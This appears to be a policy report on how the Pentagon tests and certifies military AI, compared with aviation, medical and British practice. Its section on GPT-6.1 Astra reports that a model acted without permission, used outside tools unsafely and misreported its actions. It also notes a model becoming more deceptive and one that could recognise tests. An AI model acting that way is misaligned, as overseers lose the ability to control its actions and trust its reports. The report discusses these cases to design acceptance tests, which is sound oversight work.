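| The chatbot leaves out fewer than 1% of shortages | It left out none in 299 past reports that contained one | Testers drew the reports at random and the vendor had never seen them |
| Clerks notice at least half of what it leaves out | They noticed 32 of 50 omissions that testers planted | The clerks worked at normal speed and did not know which reports had omissions |
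| The chatbot cannot change a fuel order | Testers tried to reach the ordering system and failed | The network blocks access, so safety does not depend on the chatbot obeying an instruction |
| The tested system is the one in use | Logs show the version number and settings | Only one administrator can change them, and any change triggers a retest |

If the chatbot leaves out fewer than one shortage in 100 and clerks notice at least half of those omissions, the commander will miss fewer than one shortage in 200. The brigade can be 95% confident in each of the first two claims but only about 90% confident that both are true, because either test could have given a favorable result by chance.

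An official can approve or reject this case without deciding whether the chatbot is "aligned", and can see which parts to question. The multiplication is valid only if the clerks are as good at noticing real omissions as planted ones. If the chatbot mostly overlooks shortages that a tired unit described in a confusing way, the clerks may overlook them too, and the commander could miss nearly one in 100. The past reports may also come from peacetime, when units have time to fill in forms properly.

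A more basic failure is overlooking a claim that the case needs. The table does not mention false alarms, so the chatbot could still invent shortages and send fuel to units that don't need it. Whoever wrote the case also probably wants approval, and people easily find evidence for a conclusion they already like. A reviewer from outside the programme should therefore look for missing claims and attack the argument.

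Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part of assurance cases for military agents. A programme can run every required test and file every result even though the agent it tested no longer resembles the one in the field. Richard and colleagues found that existing methods do not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. If the methods mature, they could support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission or that software stops it when it breaks a particular rule. The researchers did not assess whether people can supervise these agents, which requires experiments with human operators.

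This finding is a problem for the CDAO proposal, whose main claim is that a system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". The evidence can't support such a broad claim about a general-purpose agent. The proposal requires checks to continue after fielding, but it does not define an unacceptable risk.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

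OpenAI recently rejected one of its own models without waiting for a public standard. On 28 September 2026 it said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

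Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in one respect, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. But it was also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes by using outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said the balance was difficult to get right. OpenAI therefore had to decide how much unauthorized action to accept from a model that was better at finishing its tasks.

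Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that a model did worse than its previous version on two safety evaluations. This suggests a simple rule that a new model must do no worse than the one it replaces. Applying the rule only requires running the same tests on both models, so nobody has to decide what rate of deception is acceptable in general or define alignment completely.

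An agency could adopt the rule now. For example, it could give its old and new chatbots the same 1,000 hidden tasks and find that the old one exceeds its instructions in 3% of them and the new one in 5%. If the two were equally good, the new one would do at least that much worse by chance only about 1% of the time, so the agency would have good reason to keep the old one. With only 100 tasks each, the same difference could easily arise by chance.

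The rule accepts any new model if the old one was bad enough. If it allows each version to be one percentage point worse, so that good models aren't rejected by chance, five updates could make the system five points worse. A newer model may also be better at recognising the test, and so could look safer than its predecessor when it isn't. The agency would need to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as the previous version, and to check whether both versions recognise the test.

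It is unclear whether OpenAI followed a rule. The public reports do not name the two evaluations, give the scores, or indicate whether the company set its threshold before it saw the results. If it did, OpenAI had an acceptance criterion. If executives saw the results and then decided they were uncomfortable, that may have been good judgement, but another vendor could not copy it, and OpenAI could decide differently next time under more commercial pressure.

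The decision still shows that alignment tests can have consequences before a public standard exists. It is also easier to trust than a decision to release the model would have been, because it relied on failed tests. If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed, outsiders would have had to ask whether it had recognised the tests.

### What testers can certify today

The five-part argument is strong against certifying a general-purpose model as safe or aligned, but much weaker against certifying one version of a system for one job.

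| Property | Can testers certify it now? |
|---|---|
| Error rate on one defined task | Yes, for a fixed version and stated conditions |
| Steady answers when users reword a request | Yes, for a stated range of wordings |
| Operators' ability to notice and stop faults | Yes, for the kinds of fault in the drill |
| Limits on what a system can access | Yes, with new tests after every change |
| Staying within instructions in a set of scenarios | Testers can reject a model that fails, but a pass is weak evidence |
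| Alignment in situations that nobody has tested | No |
| Very low rate of catastrophic failure in a model with wide access | No |

A "yes" means the methods exist, but somebody still has to choose the threshold. The properties that testers can certify cover much of what an agency needs to know about the disability-claims tool or the drone's target recogniser, but much less of what a commander would want to know about Agent Network.

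For systems like Agent Network, an agency can still give the agents little authority, monitor them in use, and withdraw them if they fail, but it should describe this as accepting a risk, not certifying safety. For the narrower systems, DoD's testing manual lets a programme field a target recogniser without first setting a threshold and a confidence level, and the state of the science does not explain why.

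## Why the Pentagon has not written the standards

If testers already know how to certify a target recogniser, the reason DoD has not required a pass mark for one must lie in how the department works. Critics blame haste, a shortage of testers, responsibility spread over too many offices, and the lack of anyone who gains by demanding a test. They often give these explanations together, but the evidence for each varies a lot. If haste were the main cause, for instance, DoD would have required pass marks until it began to hurry.

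### Speed

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. He ordered CDAO to arrange with vendors for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers DoD must eliminate, alongside slow security approvals, contracting and hiring. He directed the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive non-statutory requirements.

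That power covers most of the rules on testing AI. The board cannot waive the law that requires initial operational testing of the largest weapon programmes, but Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so on a plain reading it could waive either. The strategy does not require the board to give reasons, set end dates or publish its decisions, and it is unclear which testing requirements, if any, the board has waived. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy does not mention compensating controls, which are safeguards to replace the ones waived. For example, if the board let a drone programme skip its test on independent images, the strategy would not require the programme to keep the drone away from towns until somebody had run the test.

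The 30-day target is a fairly good testable requirement because it has a measure, a threshold and a consequence for vendors that miss it. Hegseth also ordered metrics for deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", but did not require a minimum accuracy for any system. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that DoD now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks". There is a reasonable case for this view, because troops who wait two years for a useful tool face the enemy without it, and a test report does not record that harm. Hegseth had already told an audience in November 2025 that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to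 field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That means accepting more bad purchases so that troops get the good ones sooner.

Some people who want better testing share the concern about delay. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned that if DoD does not keep updating its AI, an enemy will learn to corrupt it, and corrupted AI could be worse than none. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that he expects wartime updates within hours or days. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, worried at the same event that DoD would put a personnel tool through a process designed for weapons.

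Updates that fast still leave time for quick tests, though not for slow ones. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, gives the example of equipment that suppresses roadside bombs in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). Because the bombers keep adapting, engineers may have only days or hours to produce a new version. The board recommended automated tests, with a person reviewing the overall results. Adding a pass mark to such a test takes almost no time, since someone only has to choose the number beforehand.

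Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, go further and argue that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commands hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. Both used to direct DOT&E, so they are not neutral, but some evidence supports the claim. Wallin described how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moved an AI dogfighting program to a real aircraft after it had easily beaten a human pilot in a simulator. The safety pilots switched it off in response to many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers in simulation.

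Commanders do not always wait for proof that a system works, though. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 38-day Operation Epic Fury. The latest public figures on Maven's accuracy were from 2024. The commanders may have seen newer classified results, or they may have had no better tool. The Defense Science Board notes that people sometimes use a system they do not consider trustworthy because they have no other viable option. So the argument that untested AI will go unused is probably weakest for the tools commanders want most.

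DoD published its ethical principles in 2020, the current weapons directive in 2023 and the AI testing manual in 2024, all before the strategy and all without numerical thresholds. Haste is therefore a poor explanation for why the thresholds were missing originally, though it can explain why DoD has been reluctant to add them since.

Removing barriers has not reliably made DoD faster either. War on the Rocks reports that DoD missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two chatbots joined the department's GenAI.mil portal on 31 August, almost eight months after the strategy. War on the Rocks also mentions delays that have little to do with testing AI: a new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance, and DoD takes 6 to 18 months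 to accredit its own computing facilities.

### Fewer testers

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 27 May, reduced DOT&E to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that no statute required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

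The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 the number of posts had recovered to 45. GAO found that the list of programmes under DOT&E's oversight had fallen from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for years. The cut did not cause every removal, since some programmes had finished testing and DoD had cancelled or merged others. In some cases DOT&E decided oversight was no longer necessary, and those decisions are harder to judge from outside.

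DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now covered more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Staff in a shrinking office have a reason to say the cuts went too far, but GAO also concluded that the office had less capacity to oversee testing. GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a problem the testers had missed.

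The cuts probably affected AI more than most subjects. Military Times reports that DOT&E lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space grew. Hegseth also told the office to drop work that the law does not require. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group POGO, says the law requires the office to oversee programmes above a certain cost and others that the Secretary designates as major. A cheap target recogniser or a chatbot licence can easily fall below that cost.

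Oversight of rapid purchases also has gaps. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of the "middle tier" route, which skips many of the usual steps to field new equipment quickly. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts. Action officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational testing.

Testing was short of money and people before the cuts. In August 2024 the Defense Science Board counted about $6.5 billion in unfunded construction for test facilities, which would take 65 years to fund at $100 million a year. Most of that construction would not help test chatbots, which requires computers and expert graders. The board also found staffing problems that matter more for testing AI. DoD had trouble hiring and keeping testers, and its training arm was still developing a course on testing AI,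 with limited funds.

The shortage is the best documented of the four explanations, but it is less clearly linked to the missing pass marks. DoD had already left pass marks to each programme in its AI testing manual, published five months before Hegseth cut DOT&E. The Defense Science Board considered existing test processes generally adequate for systems that recognise major military vehicles, because the targets and sensors change slowly. An office can choose a pass mark for such a system in a few meetings.

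A staff shortage better explains why the manual still excludes generative AI, because people are needed to develop the new procedures. War on the Rocks reports that CDAO's Responsible AI team was already short-staffed when it began building clearer testing processes in spring 2026, and that it then lost more staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order.

### Many offices and no owner

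Suppose an official wants every drone's target recogniser to find at least 95% of vehicles. The service that buys the drone writes its requirements, and the service's own agency runs the operational test. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment supervises the buying, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering supervises developmental testing. DOT&E approves the operational test plan if the drone is on its oversight list. CDAO knows the most about AI, but its testing guidance is advisory. Several of these offices could object to the 95% requirement, but none is clearly responsible for setting it. Even a publication can involve several offices, and DOT&E's *Publications* page lists one on AI from five.

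Some of this division is deliberate. The Defense Science Board considered putting developmental and operational testing under one director and advised against it. Developmental testers work closely with engineers to improve a design, while operational testers grade the result, and the board thought a merger would harm both jobs without making testing faster. Divided responsibility makes a common standard harder to agree on, but it doesn't prevent programmes from setting thresholds. The same offices share the testing of aircraft, and aircraft programmes write thresholds into their test plans.

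DoD has recently concentrated some of this authority. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved CDAO, which had reported directly to him, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion", although Feinberg said he aimed to unify AI work and deliver it faster. Shanahan said the move signalled to the force that AI was not a priority. A defence official told Breaking Defense (2025) that it would not add layers of review.

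After the move, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary, oversees CDAO, developmental testing and the centre that manages test ranges, so he could order a common threshold for developmental tests without the agreement of another official of his rank. But he also set up the board that can waive tests, and he receives monthly reports on how fast the priority AI projects are moving. If a test delays one of those projects, he is responsible for both the test and the delay. DOT&E remains outside his control, but Hegseth has cut back that office.

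War on the Rocks similarly argues that NSPM-11 made assurance (confidence that AI is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars without naming an office to provide it or directing any funding. The memorandum's text supports part of this, but the White House gave named officials several jobs, including the testing methods and the governance policy for national security systems. The Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA must also write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices. The President's science adviser and the director of OMB must plan access to computing, including a test range for AI.

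The memorandum gives tasks to named officials, but it does not require any single official to make the results fit together, and it does not mention CDAO, DOT&E or CAISI. More importantly, none of the named officials has to set a pass mark. They could write sound methods for measuring a chatbot's error rate without stating what rate is too high.

The point about money is right but a little unfair, because only Congress can appropriate it. The memorandum makes the test range and everything else "subject to the availability of appropriations". The one-month deadline for fielding new models comes from the January strategy. War on the Rocks also wrongly attributes that deadline to NSPM-11, where the wording is "without delay".

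Six months before the memorandum, Congress created another body, the AI Futures Steering Committee, in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Its members are senior officials, and its job includes forming policy on evaluating AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The committee could take charge of the standards, which no office does now, or it could become another office to consult.

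### Who gains from a test

A vendor selling the brigade a chatbot will usually provide test scores. War on the Rocks calls DoD's reliance on these scores a "rent-a-bench" model, in which the department borrows vendors' benchmarks instead of building its own methods and equipment. Even accurate scores may not help the brigade, because the vendor chose the tasks, the wording and which results to publish. A vendor has little reason to check whether its model confuses two villages with similar names.

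In May 2026 DoD increased the number of frontier AI vendors approved for its most secret networks from one to eight. Buyers can't compare these vendors if each uses its own benchmarks. With eight suppliers, DoD has the bargaining power to demand a common test, since a company that refuses could lose the sale to a competitor. So far, DoD has used its bargaining power mainly to remove restrictions on use, by ordering officials to put the same "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

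Project leaders also have little incentive to test strictly. Under the January strategy, CDAO ranks AI projects by speed and impact, and DoD bases future funding mainly on usage and mission impact. A leader who sets a high pass mark may miss it, and the delay will appear in the next monthly report. A weakness that nobody tests for may not appear until after the leader has left the job. CDAO could partly correct this by counting errors as part of mission impact.

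Secrecy has the side effect of protecting everyone involved from embarrassment. DoD has to keep a recogniser's weaknesses from the enemy, but it could publish whether a programme set its pass mark before testing and whether an independent tester confirmed the result. POGO reports that even DOT&E's past annual reports and links to its oversight lists have become less accessible to the public, although the office released a current oversight list in May 2026.

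DoD writes the requirements for its AI, buys it, tests it and uses it, which leaves few others who could insist on standards. Vendors will not ask for a harder test, and soldiers can't refuse a tool because its test plan has no threshold. GAO can only recommend changes, and Congress, which can compel them, depends on DoD for information. Congress asked DoD to report, within 60 days of the 2026 spending law's passage, on how the DOT&E cuts had affected testing. DoD had not delivered the report by May. In August, lawmakers were still asking for any analysis that justified the cuts, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

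### If DoD had time, staff and one owner

Even if DoD slowed down, restaffed DOT&E and put one official in charge of testing AI, the manager of the vehicle-marking program could still leave the pass mark blank. No rule forbids this, and a system can't fail a test that has no pass mark. The new official could require one, but a later official under pressure could waive the requirement.

Suppose DoD stays rushed, understaffed and divided, but a law requires every target recogniser to have a threshold and a confidence level before testing starts. Some offices would set their thresholds too low, and DOT&E would have too few people to challenge them all. But an auditor could compare the thresholds and ask why one drone needed to find 95% of vehicles and another only 70%.

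Recent history suggests that the lack of anyone outside DoD who demands a pass mark is the cause most likely to remain if DoD fixed the others. The pass marks were already missing in December 2024, when DoD issued its testing manual, even though CDAO still reported to the Deputy Secretary, DOT&E had most of its staff and the waiver board did not exist. When Hegseth later cut DOT&E, he told it to keep only the functions required by statute. The functions Congress had demanded survived, at least on paper, while oversight left to the office's discretion shrank.

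This argument works by elimination and relies on a few documents. DoD officials may instead sincerely believe that each programme knows its mission best and should decide for itself whether it needs a numerical requirement. A legal demand would not create the expertise to choose a good number either. For chatbots, the shortage of testers would almost immediately become the next obstacle.

DoD's rules set no numerical thresholds for either narrow systems or general-purpose models. If immature science were the main reason, the rules should set them for narrow systems, where testers know how to measure errors. The drone's target recogniser, for example, has no required threshold for precision or recall, even though its testers already have to measure both. Immature science better explains why Agent Network has no alignment standard, and it would still be an obstacle if Congress demanded one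 tomorrow.

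## How aviation, medicine and allied militaries certify

Aviation regulators approve airliner software by examining how the company developed and tested it, and they refuse to certify the aircraft if the evidence is incomplete. They don't measure how rarely the software fails, because that would take too long. A failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing, one computer would have to run without failure for roughly 340,000 years.

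Certification can work even when testing leaves some questions open. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies European ones, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices in the United States. These agencies and DoD's airworthiness engineers can keep a product out of use on technical grounds.

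| | Airliners | US military aircraft | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Committees of industry engineers and regulators | DoD, in a handbook that each programme tailors | Standards committees, alongside FDA guidance |
| Who tests | The manufacturer, under the regulator's supervision | The contractor and the service | The manufacturer |
| Who decides | FAA or EASA | An airworthiness authority in each service | FDA |
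| Evidence | Records linking requirements, code and tests | Proof that the aircraft meets each agreed criterion | Performance data for a stated medical use |
| Changes | The regulator approves significant ones | The authority reviews those that affect safe flight | A new submission, unless an approved plan covers the change |
| After a failure | Compulsory repairs or grounding | Flight limits or grounding | Incident reports and recalls |

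### How DO-178C ties code to requirements

The main standard for airliner software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent, ED-12C. DO-178C is formally guidance, which the FAA accepts as one way to comply with the safety regulations. A company may propose another way but must convince the FAA that it is as good, so almost everyone uses DO-178C.

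Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is Level A and must meet 71 objectives. Level D software, whose failure would be a minor problem, must meet 26, and Level E software, which cannot affect safety, has none. Some objectives require checking by someone other than the developer, and Level A has the most of these.

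Suppose the software has to warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. A high-level requirement states what the software must do, such as sound an alarm below 500 feet if the landing gear is not down. Low-level requirements state how, including which sensors the program reads and how often. Programmers write code for each low-level requirement, and testers write tests for both levels of requirements. An assessor can trace the 500-foot rule to its code and tests, or trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. If no requirement explains the line, the company has to remove it or justify it.

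At Level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The alarm depends on two conditions, so three tests are enough: low with the wheels up, high with the wheels up, and low with the wheels down. Only the first should set off the alarm.

Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash on record is attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record is impressive but narrow, because DO-178C can show that code matches its requirements but not that the requirements are safe. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software did broadly what its requirements specified, but those requirements let it act on readings from a single faulty sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, the FAA for 20 months.

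### Why a trained network breaks the chain

The vehicle-marking program can have a high-level requirement, such as finding 99% of vehicles in clear weather, but no low-level requirements, because nobody can write down how the network should recognise a truck. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) notes that traceability in machine learning is often lost at this stage.

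Checking the code does not help much either. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so processing a single photograph may run every line. The behaviour comes from millions of learned values, and none of them corresponds to a requirement.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation study that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". It adds that testers cannot rely on repeating a test when a system's output varies by design. The output of many chatbots does vary by design, but an image recogniser whose learned values are fixed normally gives the same answer to the same photograph. The FAA (2024) similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which it treats as deterministic, from "learning" AI, which can keep changing in operation. The difficulty with the recogniser is predicting its answer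 to an untested photograph.

Engineers therefore have to examine the data in place of the missing requirements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that regulators must assess the training data and the validation methods as well as the software, and that developers must establish where the model stops being reliable. Under JSP 936, a team that cannot break a requirement down into smaller ones must similarly show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the original intent.

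### The unfinished standard for machine learning

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee first published a gap analysis, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why engineers cannot reliably apply existing standards to AI. It is now writing a standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, for aircraft and ground equipment that use machine learning.

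In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish the standard in June 2026. But in late October 2026 the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

The draft uses a "W-shaped" process, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a processor for running neural networks. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W joins two Vs. Engineers design and validate the model in the first, then put it on the aircraft's own hardware and verify it there in the second, which should catch errors introduced by compressing the model. The paper says regulators will probably accept the standard as a means of compliance once it is finished, as they do DO-178C.

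The first edition will probably leave some kinds of AI for later. EUROCAE plans a separate gap analysis for reinforcement learning, due in June 2027. None of the publications it lists is specifically about language models.

### What the aviation regulators have issued

EASA has gone further than the FAA in writing rules, but its rules are not final. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular parts of aviation.

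EASA also publishes a concept paper with guidance for companies that want approval. The March 2024 edition covers AI that assists people and AI that acts under their oversight. EASA published a proposed third edition in June 2026. EASA (2026) also describes a higher level for systems that operate with little or no human intervention in real time. On that scale, the brigade's planning chatbot would be an assistant, and a drone that selected its own targets would be at the highest level.

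Two of EASA's principles would be useful to DoD. The agency warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person also needs training, clear alerts and a realistic way to override the system and recover. It also asks for more evidence the more people rely on the AI. A tool needs qualification if its output goes unchecked into safety work, but may not if somebody fully and independently verifies that output. The same brigade chatbot could therefore need much more testing once its clerks stopped reading the original reports.

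An AI system for detecting other aircraft may soon be approved, or may already have been. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the head of EASA's AI programme thought such a system might be certified early in 2026, with its safety assessed continuously in service. EASA's September summary of its AI work does not mention such a certificate.

In its 2024 roadmap for developing AI assurance methods, the FAA plans to use existing regulations as far as possible and start where an error would do least harm. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency as saying it can gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft without the assurance that scheduled passenger flights would require. Systems that keep learning in service may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification. But FAA's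 *Technical Discipline*, a page on the agency's machine-learning work, states that traditional design assurance is not enough for machine learning, so existing regulations will not be sufficient on their own.

No single technique is likely to replace the broken chain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof, monitoring the network while it runs, and building limits into the system's design each meet only some of the certification objectives.

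### DoD already grounds aircraft

On 23 June 2014 an F-35 fighter caught fire on a runway in Florida. Ten days later, the Air Force and Navy airworthiness authorities grounded the entire fleet, although the F-35 was DoD's most expensive weapon programme and was due to debut at British air shows, which it missed. When flights resumed in mid-July, the authorities restricted the aircraft's speed and manoeuvres and required an engine inspection after every three hours of flying.

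Engineers at DoD's airworthiness authorities work outside the office that buys the aircraft, so DoD can put a technical judgement ahead of a schedule. The engineers and that office agree on which criteria apply, mostly from the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, and the programme must produce evidence for each. The handbook is only guidance, but service policy requires an aircraft to meet the agreed criteria before it flies, unless an official accepts the risk of missing one. The greater the risk, the more senior that official has to be.

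An airworthiness authority doesn't have to understand a learned component completely if conventional equipment can contain it. DARPA's AI dogfighting program used the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. The aircraft has "safety trips" that disconnect an experimental controller when it approaches preset limits. Testers could check the trips without knowing why the AI chose a particular turn.

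This method protects the aircraft but not the people it might attack. If the drone's target recogniser does not affect how the drone flies, airworthiness reviewers could approve the drone without checking how often the recogniser mistakes a tractor for a tank.

Weapon safety boards review whether a weapon could explode, launch or otherwise cause an accident, and a programme normally needs its board's agreement before it fields the weapon. The US Navy created its board after a fire on the aircraft carrier *Forrestal* killed 134 sailors in 1967, and the US Air Force has a separate board for non-nuclear munitions.

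For software, the boards can draw on a DoD safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which works somewhat like DO-178C. Engineers decide how much analysis and testing the software needs based on the severity of a possible accident and the amount of control the software has. The most dangerous combination requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Software that only informs a person's decision needs less scrutiny.

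A learned component satisfies the testing part of this standard more easily than the code analysis, for the same reason as in aviation. The programme can reduce the AI's control by adding independent safeguards, such as conventional software that blocks firing outside a set area. The boards can examine that software by their usual methods, but it would not stop the drone from attacking an ambulance inside the area. To judge that risk, the boards would need an agreed measure of target recognition, and neither the handbook nor the safety standard sets one.

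### Approving medical updates in advance

Makers of medical devices with AI want to update them often, which raises a problem that aviation mostly avoids. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022, Congress explicitly allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

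Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a company's plan describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The guidance is advisory, but an approved plan is part of the device's authorisation, so a company that departs from the plan generally needs a new submission.

Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding in brain scans and wants to retrain it for two new scanners. The FDA approves the company's plan before the results are known. The plan might require the new version to find at least 95% of the bleeds in 1,000 hidden scans and do no worse than the old version on the original scanners (the numbers are invented). The company can release the new version under the plan if it meets both requirements, but not if it finds only 94% of the bleeds.

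The FDA's approach to planned changes probably would not work for a general-purpose model as a whole if the vendor replaces it every few months. The FDA expects planned changes to be specific and testable and to keep the device within its intended use. Installing the vendor's next release is not a specific change, because the new model may differ from the old one in every respect. A chatbot that staff can ask anything also has no fixed intended use.

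Approving updates in advance could work for an AI system that does a single job. A brigade that uses a chatbot only to summarise fuel reports could have a test approved instead of a list of changes, then install any new model that passes. It would need to keep the old model until the new one has passed, which is impossible if the vendor withdraws old models at short notice.

The supply of test material also limits testing. If each monthly update must pass 546 trials without an error to keep the yearly risk of a wrong pass near 5%, and testers use each hidden report only once, they need 6,552 reports of real shortages a year. A single brigade is unlikely to have that many, though the whole Army might.

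A change plan also depends on learning about failures after approval. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the FDA can order a recall if a device is dangerous enough. An agency that adopted only the faster updates would lack both safeguards.

### What JSP 936 requires in Britain

JSP 936 is the British military's main policy on AI. The UK Ministry of Defence published Part 1, a directive, in November 2024. The directive binds the ministry's staff and defines "must" as compulsory and "should" as recommended good practice. Suppliers have to comply only as far as their contracts require. The directive covers reinforcement learning and language models, both of which DoD's testing manual leaves out, but exempts common office tools when the risk is low.

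The directive comes close to the rule that DoD lacks. Teams must choose their own numerical performance targets for the conditions in which they will use the AI, and show that the AI meets them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the AI replaces a person or an older system, teams must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable, and may then aim to do at least as well. However, the directive does not clearly require teams to set the targets before they see the results.

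Teams must keep training, testing and verification data separate, and a different team uses the verification data. After an update, teams must test old behaviour as well as new. The ministry's usual military standards for safety and software also apply where appropriate.

Who approves a project depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. The organisation running the project approves minor and moderate cases, and major ones go to a defence-wide committee. Severe and critical cases go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of service until somebody at the right level has reviewed it. This is a clearer consequence than anything in DoD's Responsible AI tenets.

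The cover note softens the policy by calling it, in many respects, an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The directive also allows "tailoring" if a team assesses and manages the extra risk, but sets no time limit. This may be more honest than demanding methods that do not exist, but a team could go years without complying while still planning to.

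The UK Ministry of Defence has put in place some of the structure to support the policy. Each major organisation must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must submit a yearly assurance statement backed by auditable evidence. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the officers' work. *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the ministry's AI centre opened an "AI Model Arena" in March 2026. Burges Salmon, another law firm, describes official guidance with checklists, evidence requirements and escalation routes, although the guidance's section on law and ethics was unfinished when the firm described it.

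Finding people to do the checking may be harder. JSP 936 acknowledges that the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that several factors limit the supply of AI assurance services and demand for them.

An assurance case can become mere paperwork, as Britain's Nimrod safety case did. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. The Ministry of Defence then created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the teams that run the aircraft. JSP 936 did not create a similar regulator for AI.

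### NATO's missing certificate

NATO set itself a much shorter timetable. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a responsible AI certification standard on 7 February 2023, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. The standard was meant to turn NATO's principles on subjects such as lawfulness, reliability and bias into practical checks.

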